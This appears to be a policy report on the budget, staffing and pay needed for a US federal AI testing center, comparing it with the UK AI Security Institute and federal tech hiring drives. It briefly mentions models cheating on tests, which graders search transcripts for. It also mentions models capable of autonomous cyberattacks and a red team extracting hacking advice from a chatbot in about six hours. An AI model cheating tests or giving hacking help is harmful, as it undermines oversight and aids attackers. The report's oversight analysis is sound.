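The estimate is for a testing center that companies work with voluntarily. A regulator with enforcement powers would also need people to write rules, inspect companies, investigate violations and fight lawsuits. The Institute for Progress also kept its staffing figures low because it expects people outside government to do much of the research on backdoors, and agencies such as the Energy Department to help test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

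Computing could also cost more than the estimate allows. An 8% share comes to less than $6 million a year for the equipped center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities and puts the cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million for setup.

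A regulator could therefore cost much more than $84 million a year. But most of the extra employees would be lawyers, investigators and inspectors, whom federal agencies already hire in large numbers. The regulator's budget could double without its need for frontier AI experts growing nearly as much.

### What Congress has provided

The testing center has had only a fraction of this money. In January, President Trump signed the law that funds the Commerce Department for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for the center. That wording does not guarantee the center a minimum amount.

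The $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The Institute for Progress arrived at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. It counted only half because the loan covered two fiscal years, 2025 and 2026. The government approved the loan before the AI Action Plan existed, for a narrower set of tasks.

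For fiscal year 2027, the president asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million. Either amount would roughly pay for the institute's limited center. The institute noted that the administration prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

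Congress has not yet enacted a full budget for 2027. The fiscal year began in October under a stopgap law, Public Law 119-103 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The Senate's spending bill for the Commerce Department was still a committee draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). Stopgap laws generally fund agencies at the previous year's rate, so the center probably still has about $10 million a year, without the loan.

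A separate House bill would give the center a legal basis and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right budget or number of experts.

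Each employee costs about $456,000 a year, including overhead, contracts and computing, based on the Institute for Progress's ratios. Dividing each of these sums by that figure gives an approximate number of staff.

| Annual budget | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 |
| $15 million (2026, including the loan) | 33 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 44 |
| $26 million (limited center) | 57 |
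| $28 million (2027 request) | 61 |
| $84 million (equipped center) | 184 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 219 |

A budget of $10 million would support 22 people, which is close to the number the center had in 2025, so its budget alone could explain its small size. Nobody has yet tested whether it could recruit 50 or 100 people on federal employment terms.

Moving money within NIST could help. The Institute for Progress suggests taking some from NIST's main research account, about 70% of which it considers flexible. But that account also faces proposed cuts. The president's request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version would cut them to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Under either proposal, the center would compete with other laboratories for less money.

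### How the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers

A regulator can also manage with a smaller staff by letting companies do much of the checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long avoided hiring a great many more engineers this way. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, some Boeing employees approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf. FAA engineers supervise them and can keep the most important decisions for themselves, so they must know enough to recognize which decisions those are.

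Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

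The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system in 2019. It found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel still thought that delegating certification work to company employees could be safe if the FAA was sufficiently engaged. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the employees who act on its behalf.

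An AI regulator that relied on companies' own tests could easily run into the same trouble as the FAA. A company might retrain a model after testing it, or give an AI agent access to new tools, and describe this as a minor update. Someone at the regulator would have to recognize why the change mattered. The FAA had decades of experience and established engineering methods, while methods for testing frontier models are still immature. Delegation would let an AI regulator manage with fewer frontier AI experts, but it would need good ones, and they would have to hear about changes in time to act.

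### Whether AI tools could replace some of the staff

AI models can take over part of the work. The testing center already automates some of its red-teaming and cyber evaluations, according to NIST. Models can also write test software and search long transcripts for signs that another model cheated. They should save the most time in running tests, much of which is repetitive. They will probably help less with deciding what to test or judging whether a result would hold up outside the test.

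The Institute for Progress describes no savings from AI tools in its estimate, but its figures can be used to gauge their possible size. If tools halved the number of people needed to monitor AI and run tests, which the institute puts at 39, the equipped center would need about 20 fewer employees, or roughly a tenth of its staff. If they also halved the 70 needed to develop tests and standards, it would need about 55 fewer in total, or 30%. Only a saving of about that size would make recruitment much easier.

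AI tools also create more work for a regulator. Companies can use them to develop models faster, which leaves more models to test, and AI agents that work for hours produce very long records to review. Members of the House Science Committee added another duty to the bill on the testing center, which would require the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

Many of the best AI tools come from the companies the regulator would oversee. If the regulator used an Anthropic model to grade tests of other Anthropic models, the grader might share their blind spots. Using graders from several companies would help, but an expert would still have to check samples of their work by hand. The staff still needed after automation would probably be the most senior, who can tell when a test or an automated grader is wrong. A regulator that used AI tools heavily might therefore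 need fewer engineers overall but still have to recruit the experts whom AI companies pay the most.

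## Whether government pay is too low to attract AI experts

AI companies pay frontier AI experts about twice the salary that a federal agency normally can, or about five times as much including stock. Yet the British government has recruited about 100 people to its AI testing institute, where the top salary for most of them is almost the same as the US federal ceiling. Low pay deters many candidates, but evidently not all. Whether it deters a particular candidate depends largely on how much company stock they already own.

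### Salaries in government and at AI companies

A 1% federal pay raise in January 2026 increased the pay ceilings only slightly. The General Schedule cap rose by $2,000 to $197,200, and the cap on combined salary and awards rose by $2,500 to $253,100, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

Base pay for grade 15 runs from $126,384 to $164,301, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists a 33.94% increase for employees around Washington. This would bring someone there on the top step to about $220,000 a year, but the cap on federal pay reduces that by nearly $23,000. A grade 14 engineer in Washington starts at about $144,000.

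The few senior scientific posts outside the General Schedule pay between $151,661 and $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Senior executives have the same pay range, so an agency can't pay a scientist more than $228,000 by promoting them into management. Some agencies have special powers to pay more.

Salaries at AI companies start at about the federal maximum. OpenAI's *Research Engineer Frontier Evals and Environments*, a posting for work much like the testing center's, offered $205,000 to $380,000 plus stock. A federal agency could match the bottom of that range with a senior scientific post, but not the $380,000 to $500,000 plus stock offered in OpenAI's *Researcher Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*.

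Anthropic pays similar salaries on its Frontier Red Team, a small group that studies what the company's models could do if misused or acting on their own. The range was $320,000 to $485,000 in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* and went up to $850,000 in *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job studying highly autonomous AI.

| Job | Annual salary, without stock or bonus |
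|---|---|
| Federal grade 14, Washington | $144,000 to $187,000 |
| Federal grade 15, Washington | $169,000 to $197,200 |
| Federal senior scientific post | $151,661 to $228,000 |
| OpenAI evaluation engineer | $205,000 to $380,000 |
| OpenAI cybersecurity risk researcher | $380,000 to $500,000 |
| Anthropic cyber red-teamer | $320,000 to $485,000 |
| Anthropic autonomy red-teamer | $320,000 to $850,000 |

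The salary gap is proportionally widest at the start of a career. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) offered early-career researchers a base salary of $295,000, plus stock. A new federal employee with a master's degree typically qualifies for grade 9, and one with a doctorate for grade 11. In Dallas, these grades start at $67,100 and $81,186, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Pay in Washington is about 5% higher, so a new PhD there would earn roughly $85,000, less than a third of the base salary OpenAI offered.

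Frontier AI experts have to give up at least half of their salary to join the government, before counting any stock, while federal professionals in other fields give up much less. A 2024 Congressional Budget Office report found that federal employees with no more than a high school education earned about 17% more in wages in 2022 than similar private-sector workers. Those with a bachelor's degree earned about 10% less, and those with a professional degree or doctorate about 29% less. Including benefits, which are relatively generous in the federal government, narrowed the gap for the most educated group to 22%. The government has long managed to hire lawyers and scientists despite a pay gap of roughly that size.

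### Bonuses and stock

Job postings rarely say how large the bonus or stock award is, so a company's accounts are more useful for estimating total pay. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of that year, or $106,920 per employee per month. That comes to almost $1.3 million per employee a year.

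Most of this was stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) put the quarter's stock-based compensation at $1.07 billion. If the $1.7 billion includes all of that, the average Anthropic employee received about $810,000 a year in stock and cost the company about $475,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The average covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and a few very large awards could have raised it a lot.

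Accountants generally value a stock award on the day the company grants it, so these figures leave out any later rise in the share price, which has been very large at Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and it was valued at about $1.5 trillion in its public offering.

At the offer price of $83, the shares behind Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million per employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cautioned that this average does not show what any individual holds, because the prospectus gives only totals. The figure is also before taxes and the cost of exercising options, which is small at an average of $2.91 a share.

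Estimates of how the wealth is spread are rougher. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million in stock after the offering, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. CNBC's figure for the second group was at least 400.

The most famous offers, which Meta made during a hiring spree in 2025, are a poor guide to normal pay. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the claim "fake news" in his own case. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5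 billion over six years, but Meta disputed that description too.

Even if accurate, the reports concern a handful of people whom several companies wanted to run major research projects. A regulator does not need to hire them. Pay on this scale also does not reliably keep people. Kabir noted that a researcher whom Meta had reportedly recruited for more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after a year.

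### Four years in each job

A company's stock award usually vests over about four years, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages. A government stint could plausibly last that long too, so four years is a reasonable period for comparing the two jobs.

The calculation assumes that a mid-career engineer joins the government in Washington at grade 14, step 1, and moves up a step each year. At an AI company, the same engineer earns $320,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range for red-teamers, and receives $400,000 a year in stock, about half of Anthropic's average. A senior researcher earns $228,000 in government, the most an agency can normally pay. At an AI company, the researcher earns $500,000, the top of OpenAI's range for cybersecurity risk researchers, and receives $800,000 a year in stock, close to Anthropic's average. The calculation leaves out bonuses, benefits, taxes and general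 pay raises, and assumes a constant share price.

| Four-year total | Federal salary | Company salary | Company salary and stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career engineer | $604,000 | $1.28 million | $2.88 million |
| Senior researcher | $912,000 | $2 million | $5.2 million |

The engineer gives up about $2.3 million by choosing the government, and the researcher gives up about $4.3 million. Stock makes up 70% to 75% of each loss. If the stock became worthless, the company would still have paid each of them a little over twice the federal salary. If all the stock awards doubled in value, the engineer's loss would rise to $3.9 million.

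The result depends heavily on the stock assumption, but the gap is still large under a more cautious one. If the engineer earned Mahmood's median for software engineers at AI companies, just over $500,000 a year in total pay, the loss would be about $1.4 million.

Federal benefits add little over so short a period. An employee needs five years of service to earn a federal pension, so someone who leaves after four gets none. The government pays up to 5% of salary into a retirement savings account, which would add about $30,000 for the engineer.

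Doubling the engineer's federal salary would close only about a quarter of the pay gap. Higher pay ceilings would therefore help most in recruiting people who are already willing to go without company stock but have a mortgage or children to support, and would do little to attract someone who wants to get rich.

### Unvested stock and conflicts of interest

People who already work for an AI company have more to lose than the comparison suggests, because they normally forfeit any unvested stock when they leave. On the day Anthropic went public, its employees held about 1.03 billion stock units that would vest only if they stayed, according to EconoTimes. At the offer price, these were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee.

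An engineer who received $1.6 million of Anthropic stock in March 2025, vesting evenly over four years, would still have had more than half of it unvested in November 2026. By then the company's valuation had risen 24-fold, though its share price had risen less because some of the increase came from selling new shares. If the share price had risen only tenfold, the engineer would forfeit about $9 million by leaving. That is several times the gap in the four-year comparison, and no plausible federal salary could make up for it.

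The engineer can keep the vested shares but may then be unable to do the new job. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to work personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation. Instead of selling, an official may stay out of any matter that affects the shares or ask the agency for a waiver, which it can grant if the holding is too small to be likely to influence the official's work.

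A finding that an Anthropic model is unsafe could move Anthropic's share price and perhaps its competitors', so an engineer who tests frontier models and owns Anthropic stock would have to avoid much of the testing center's most important work. Federal ethics rules exempt small holdings in public companies, up to $15,000 for a matter that involves a particular company. Few people leaving Anthropic would own so little, so in practice most would have to sell their stock.

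AI company employees who join the government may not be able to sell their shares immediately. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes available after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI had not yet gone public when Anthropic did, and employees of a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale. Until new officials sell their shares, they have to stay away from matters that affect those shares.

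Even after selling the shares, a federal employee generally needs permission to work on a matter in which their former company is directly involved for a year after leaving it. The restriction lasts two years if the company made a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the person might join the government. A company that lets stock vest early to reduce the employee's financial loss therefore risks triggering the longer restriction. At a testing center, a former Anthropic engineer could spend the first year mostly on models from OpenAI and Google.

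### How the tax deferral works

Selling a large block of shares can lead to a large tax bill. To keep this from discouraging people from taking government jobs, Congress lets officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell. Before selling, an official must get a "certificate of divestiture" from the Office of Government Ethics confirming that the sale is reasonably necessary to avoid a conflict of interest. The official then has 60 days after the sale to put the proceeds into US government bonds or a diversified fund, such as one that tracks the whole stock market.

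The official can defer capital gains tax on the sale until they sell the new investment, which takes on the old shares' purchase price for tax purposes.

For example, an early employee might own shares that cost $100,000 and are now worth $10 million. An ordinary sale would create a federal tax bill of about $2.4 million at the top rate of 23.8%. With a certificate, all $10 million stays invested. If the fund returned 5% a year, the postponed tax would earn almost $120,000 a year, which is most of a grade 14 salary.

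The relief covers only capital gains, so it does not apply to the income from stock units when they vest or to the profit from exercising many employee options, both of which the tax code treats as ordinary pay. It also excludes special government employees, the part-time and short-term officials whom agencies often use to bring in outside experts.

### When stock wealth helps recruitment

Large stock gains let some of the people who would be most useful in government afford to work there. Someone with $10 million in a diversified fund could withdraw 4% a year, or $400,000, and would hardly need a federal salary. More than half of Anthropic's employees may now own that much on paper. Some already had cash before the public offering. According to Sacra, the company arranged a share sale of $5 billion to $6 billion for current and former employees in February 2026.

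On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Palazzolo asked in The Information whether it would lead many employees to leave (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). If many do leave, the government will be competing for them with startups, charities, other AI companies and early retirement. It would have a better chance of hiring these people than those still waiting for their stock to vest.

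For others, the gains make leaving harder. The people with the most unvested stock tend to be those the company has recently tried hardest to keep, and they may well have the most current knowledge. Selling vested shares also means giving up any further rise in the price. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, co-founded the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his Anthropic stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and has since gone public at about 375 times that valuation. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026.

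Few future recruits will give up such large gains by selling their shares. A company worth $1.5 trillion can hardly grow another 375-fold, and its shares could fall. Many financial advisers would tell an employee with nearly all their savings in one company to sell some of it anyway. For that employee, a certificate of divestiture is a benefit of the job. Losing unvested stock is a more serious obstacle, and the tax rules don't address it.

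Some of the best candidates may therefore be people who have never worked for an AI company, such as new PhDs, academics and researchers at nonprofits. They would give up a great deal of future income, but they have no stock to forfeit or sell and would not have to avoid testing a former employer's models. However, they know less about how the companies train and protect their models.

Money matters even to people who believe in their employer's mission. Anthropic presents itself as devoted to AI safety, but Fore reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that it now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Dario Amodei is reportedly concerned that AI workers are putting money first.

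### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the best available test of whether frontier AI experts will work for a government salary. It grew out of a 2023 meeting where the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how fast AI was advancing. A government taskforce had been recruiting for several months when Sunak announced the institute at an international AI safety summit that November.

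The AI Security Institute hired quickly. According to the timeline on its website, it recruited advisers and professors from Oxford and Cambridge in the first 11 weeks, and then research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another 23 researchers started between October 2023 and February 2024. By May 2024, less than a year after recruitment began, the technical team had more than 30 researchers, including the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute had roughly 100 employees in total by May 2026, according to The Star.

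The UK's AI Security Institute pays well by British civil service standards. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents. The job is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital and data staff. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance." At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, to the employee's pension.

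The top salary of £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly below the General Schedule cap of $197,200. Pay at the lower levels is also fairly close to federal pay. The starting level of £65,000 to £75,000 is roughly $87,000 to $101,000, close to what a new PhD could earn at grade 11 in Washington. The British government had to go outside its usual pay framework to offer this much, but American agencies can already do so under ordinary rules.

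Many of the institute's recruits gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, The Star reported. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, went there after Harvard instead of joining a technology company in San Francisco.

The staff also appear to be good at the work. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

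Recruitment is still difficult, and The Star linked this to the salary limit. The institute opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, partly to reach more of the people it wanted to hire. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, which suggests that even the British government thought its normal maximum was too low for the top jobs.

Retention is harder to judge because the institute's timeline lists arrivals but no departures, and a staff of 100 could equally reflect people staying or a steady supply of replacements. Some employees call their time at the institute a "tour of duty," so they presumably expect to leave after a few years. In May 2026 the institute had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

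### Slower hiring at the Incubator for AI and the EU AI Office

Another British unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, had much more trouble hiring. The government set it up in November 2023 to build AI tools for the civil service, such as one that summarizes responses to public consultations. In February 2024 the deputy prime minister promised it would have 70 staff. It had 46 at the start of June 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). It had also spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget for the previous financial year, and the department in charge attributed the underspending mainly to "delays in recruitment."

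The incubator's average salary was £67,300, almost twice the civil service median but near the bottom of the AI Security Institute's range, which fits the view that pay matters. But recently advertised jobs had drawn nearly 250 applications, so enough people were willing to work for what the unit paid. Either too few of them were good enough or the government took too long to hire the ones who were. The department denied that the incubator had hiring problems, saying that "we want the very best talent and that means recruitment can take time."

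The work may have mattered as much as the salary. An engineer who summarizes consultation responses for the civil service could do similar work at a private firm for higher pay, but someone who wants to test several companies' unreleased models for dangerous abilities has few other places to do it. The comparison can't separate the two effects because the AI Security Institute offered both higher pay and more unusual work.

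The European Commission's AI Office is closer to a regulator, since it enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024 and reported more than 125 in 2025. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so it gives little indication of how many frontier AI experts the office has. The Commission hired many of the technical staff as contract agents on its standard pay scales. In mid-2025, several months after advertising for a lead scientific adviser, it had still not filled the post. The AI Office shows that a public body with enforcement powers can reach a reasonable size quickly, but it is weaker evidence than the British institute about hiring for the most specialized jobs.

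### How far the British results apply to the United States

The British institute hired more than 30 researchers in under a year, which undermines the claim that no government can recruit frontier AI experts at around $195,000 a year. The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of a well-funded American testing center, which might need roughly 60 such experts. That is about twice as many as the British hired, but the center could recruit from a much larger country with most of the leading AI companies.

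The salary limit also does not explain why the American center is so much smaller than the British institute. Both can offer engineers about the same top salary, but the British government has committed £360 million (about $480 million) to its institute, far more than Congress has given the American center.

Even at equal salaries, a British engineer who joins the institute may give up less pay than an American who joins the testing center, because technology companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco. The institute can also consider applicants of any nationality, while federal agencies mostly have to hire citizens. The institute has also had steady funding and direct access to the prime minister's office. The American center has lacked both, and a higher salary cap would not provide them.

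The British institute has no power to regulate. Its researchers help companies fix their models and get early access to the models in return. Some of those researchers might enjoy enforcing the law against the same companies, but others might not want that job at any salary.

Finally, much of the British hiring took place before AI companies' stock became so valuable. A researcher who left Anthropic in November 2026 would have forfeited many times as much money as one who left in early 2024 with the same number of unvested shares. The rise in stock values has not stopped the institute from growing since 2024, but hiring directly from the AI companies would probably be harder for a new American regulator today than the institute's early success suggests.

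## What the federal hiring drives of 2023 to 2026 achieved

The British institute recruited its first researchers within months. Since 2023, two US administrations have also tried to hire technical staff quickly, through much larger drives across many agencies. Both administrations' drives attracted far more interest than agencies could handle and fell behind schedule in putting people to work. They are weaker evidence about hiring frontier AI experts, because the published counts almost never separate those experts from ordinary engineers, data scientists and policy staff.

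### The U.S. Digital Service as a model

Most of these drives borrow from the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team that the Obama administration created in August 2014. The government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, had broken down at launch the year before, and a small group of engineers, some from technology companies, had helped repair it. The administration wanted a standing team that could do the same for other agencies.

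The Digital Service hired recruits through excepted-service appointments for a limited term, often two years and at most four, so an engineer could treat the job as a break from a private-sector career. Its recruiters appealed to well-paid engineers in industry with the chance to fix systems that veterans or patients depended on.

It also had its own technical staff read résumés and interview candidates, which was unusual. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of competitive job announcements open to the public relied on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé review by personnel staff. Starting in 2019, the Digital Service and OPM piloted expert screening at other agencies, and the Chance to Compete Act later encouraged it across the government.

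By April 2024 the Digital Service had more than 200 technologists and support staff, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a progress report to President Biden. That is slightly more than the Institute for Progress's "equipped" testing center would employ. A small federal unit can therefore recruit technical staff on that scale, though the Digital Service took years to do it. Its staff mostly rebuilt public services, which takes different skills from attacking a frontier model. President Trump turned the Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025.

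### The AI talent surge of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, began a "National AI Talent Surge." The government wanted to hire people to help agencies use AI, to write and enforce rules for it, and to oversee federal research.

The task force that ran the hiring drive included officials from the White House, OPM and the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies. It opened a single website for applicants and supported job fairs where some agencies made tentative offers on the spot. Besides the direct-hire authority for AI jobs, OPM let agencies make temporary excepted-service appointments of up to four years. In the first several months, agencies used direct hire in only about 30% of their AI-related job postings.

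In the month after the order, AI applications to the government's technology recruiting programs rose by an average of 288%. Two fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications in two weeks. Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found the Digital Service, said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that people with these skills do want to work in government, though she had often heard that they don't.

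Hiring grew more slowly. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles, and the recruiting programs had added another 22. In July, the White House reported more than 200 hires. In November, OPM (2024) reported that more than 250 "AI practitioners" had started work in the first year. This appears to be the last official count.

Civilian agencies had planned to hire another 500 people by the end of September 2025, and said they would need over 350 more. Reaching 500 in 18 months meant hiring about 28 a month, but the official counts suggest that agencies and programs together added only about 11 a month between March and October 2024. That estimate is rough because each count is a minimum, but the surge was probably well behind schedule even before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

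Some observers still thought it had done well. Denise Zheng, the chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, called 200 hires "quite impressive" when large companies and universities were competing for the same people. Pat Tamburrino, a former chief personnel official at the Defense Department, considered the number of hires less important than the new hiring powers, which would make later recruitment easier.

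The hiring counts are a poor measure of how many frontier AI experts joined the government, because the task force defined the roles so broadly. They included data scientists and software engineers, but also economists, sociologists, civil rights lawyers, program managers and recruiters. Government Executive reported that the recruits would generally help agencies write AI policy and work out how to use the technology. The Pentagon's targets alone were too high to be met only with frontier AI experts. It planned to hire more than 2,500 people for AI and AI-enabling roles by the end of fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going*.

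The most useful breakdown covers 114 people whom two programs, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps, expected to hire in 2024. They planned for 35 AI specialists, 51 people in AI-enabling roles, and 28 in other technical work. If the surge's 250 hires were split between AI specialists and AI-enabling staff in the same proportion, about 100 were AI specialists. This estimate is a guess, and many AI specialists have never built or tested a frontier model.

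### The AI Corps and the Digital Corps

The Department of Homeland Security ran its own drive during the surge, announcing in February 2024 that it would hire 50 experts that year for an AI Corps. In April, before the department had announced any recruits, the task force called the program one of the most successful uses of direct hire. The department had recruited the first 10 experts by late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024).

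The only later count comes from a weak source, an article on an AI auditing company's website. In a 2026 update to that article, *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires*, Werner (2024) said the corps had grown to more than 30 technologists. If that is right, the department got at least 60% of the way to its goal.

MeriTalk reported that the first 10 hires had backgrounds in machine learning, data science, product management, software and cybersecurity. Their projects dealt with immigration services, online child abuse and the protection of critical infrastructure. Some may have been able to test frontier models, but the department hired them mainly to put AI to use.

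The corps' director, Michael Boyce, found direct hire very helpful but thought federal job titles put off good applicants. Agencies often advertise AI jobs as "IT specialist," a title many AI experts don't understand. Boyce challenged his audience to find an IT specialist on a big technology company's careers page, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*. His team advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead.

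The U.S. Digital Corps, which the Biden administration created in 2021, recruits people at the start of their careers. The General Services Administration employs the fellows and lends them to other agencies for two years. They can then move into permanent federal jobs. The program planned to hire 80 fellows in 2024, but the cohort was about 70.

That is close to the program's target, and its design may help explain why. One agency chose the fellows, paired them with host agencies and put them on its own payroll, so no candidate had to wait for a second agency to decide on an offer. But the program is for beginners. Fellows start at grade 9, earning $86,000 in Washington, and work in areas such as software, data science, design and cybersecurity. There is no published count of frontier AI experts among them.

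The Digital Corps announced no new cohort in 2025 because of a federal hiring freeze and still had not brought one in by May 2026. It graduated its largest class that July, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the ceremony that "this government has starved for talent."

### The U.S. Tech Force

OPM announced its own, much larger program, the U.S. Tech Force, in December 2025. OPM aims to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early-career, in agencies for up to two years. Teams of engineers and data scientists would work under managers from industry. OPM presented the program as part of the president's effort to lead the world in AI.

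OPM finds and tests the candidates, and each agency decides whom to hire and pays for them from its own budget. Candidates go through a technical assessment, a résumé review and an interview before OPM adds them to a list shared by all participating agencies. The screening resembles the Digital Service's, but on a far larger scale. Agencies hire the candidates under Schedule A, part of the excepted service.

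Recruits enter at grade 14 and earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The bottom of that range is about half the base salary that OpenAI offered early-career researchers in 2026, but far more than beginners normally earn in government. OPM was able to offer this much without a new pay law by putting beginners in a grade normally reserved for experienced staff. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience and skills typical of grade 14, and wondered how their pay would affect their colleagues' morale.

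About 40 companies had agreed to help Tech Force by May 2026, and OPM announced nine more in June. They offer training, consider Tech Force alumni for jobs, and lend managers, who take leave from their employers. The managers don't have to sell their stock, and in March the Justice Department approved a plan to let them keep their deferred pay. "I think we can deal with the ethics issues," Kupor said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

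This arrangement would remove the biggest financial obstacle to government work for an engineer at an AI company, the loss of unvested stock. The arrangement would be much harder to defend at a regulator. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all partners, and a manager on leave from one of them would be overseeing tests of a company whose shares they still owned, or of its competitors. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* predicted that agencies would have to review such conflicts case by case, and said the uncertainty could deter senior managers in particular. By late May, only three or four managers were in the process of joining.

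Fortune (2025) reported that Kupor originally hoped to have the first cohort at work by the end of March 2026. More than 35,000 people had expressed interest by mid-January, though this was not a count of completed applications. OPM released its first two lists of candidates in March, and a third in April brought the total to just over 700, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By late May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work.

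Hiring then sped up. About 60 people were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), an average of nearly 90 new starts a month. The program had reached half its goal 11 months after its launch. It failed to meet its schedule, but it put about twice as many technologists to work in that time as the talent surge had in 12 months.

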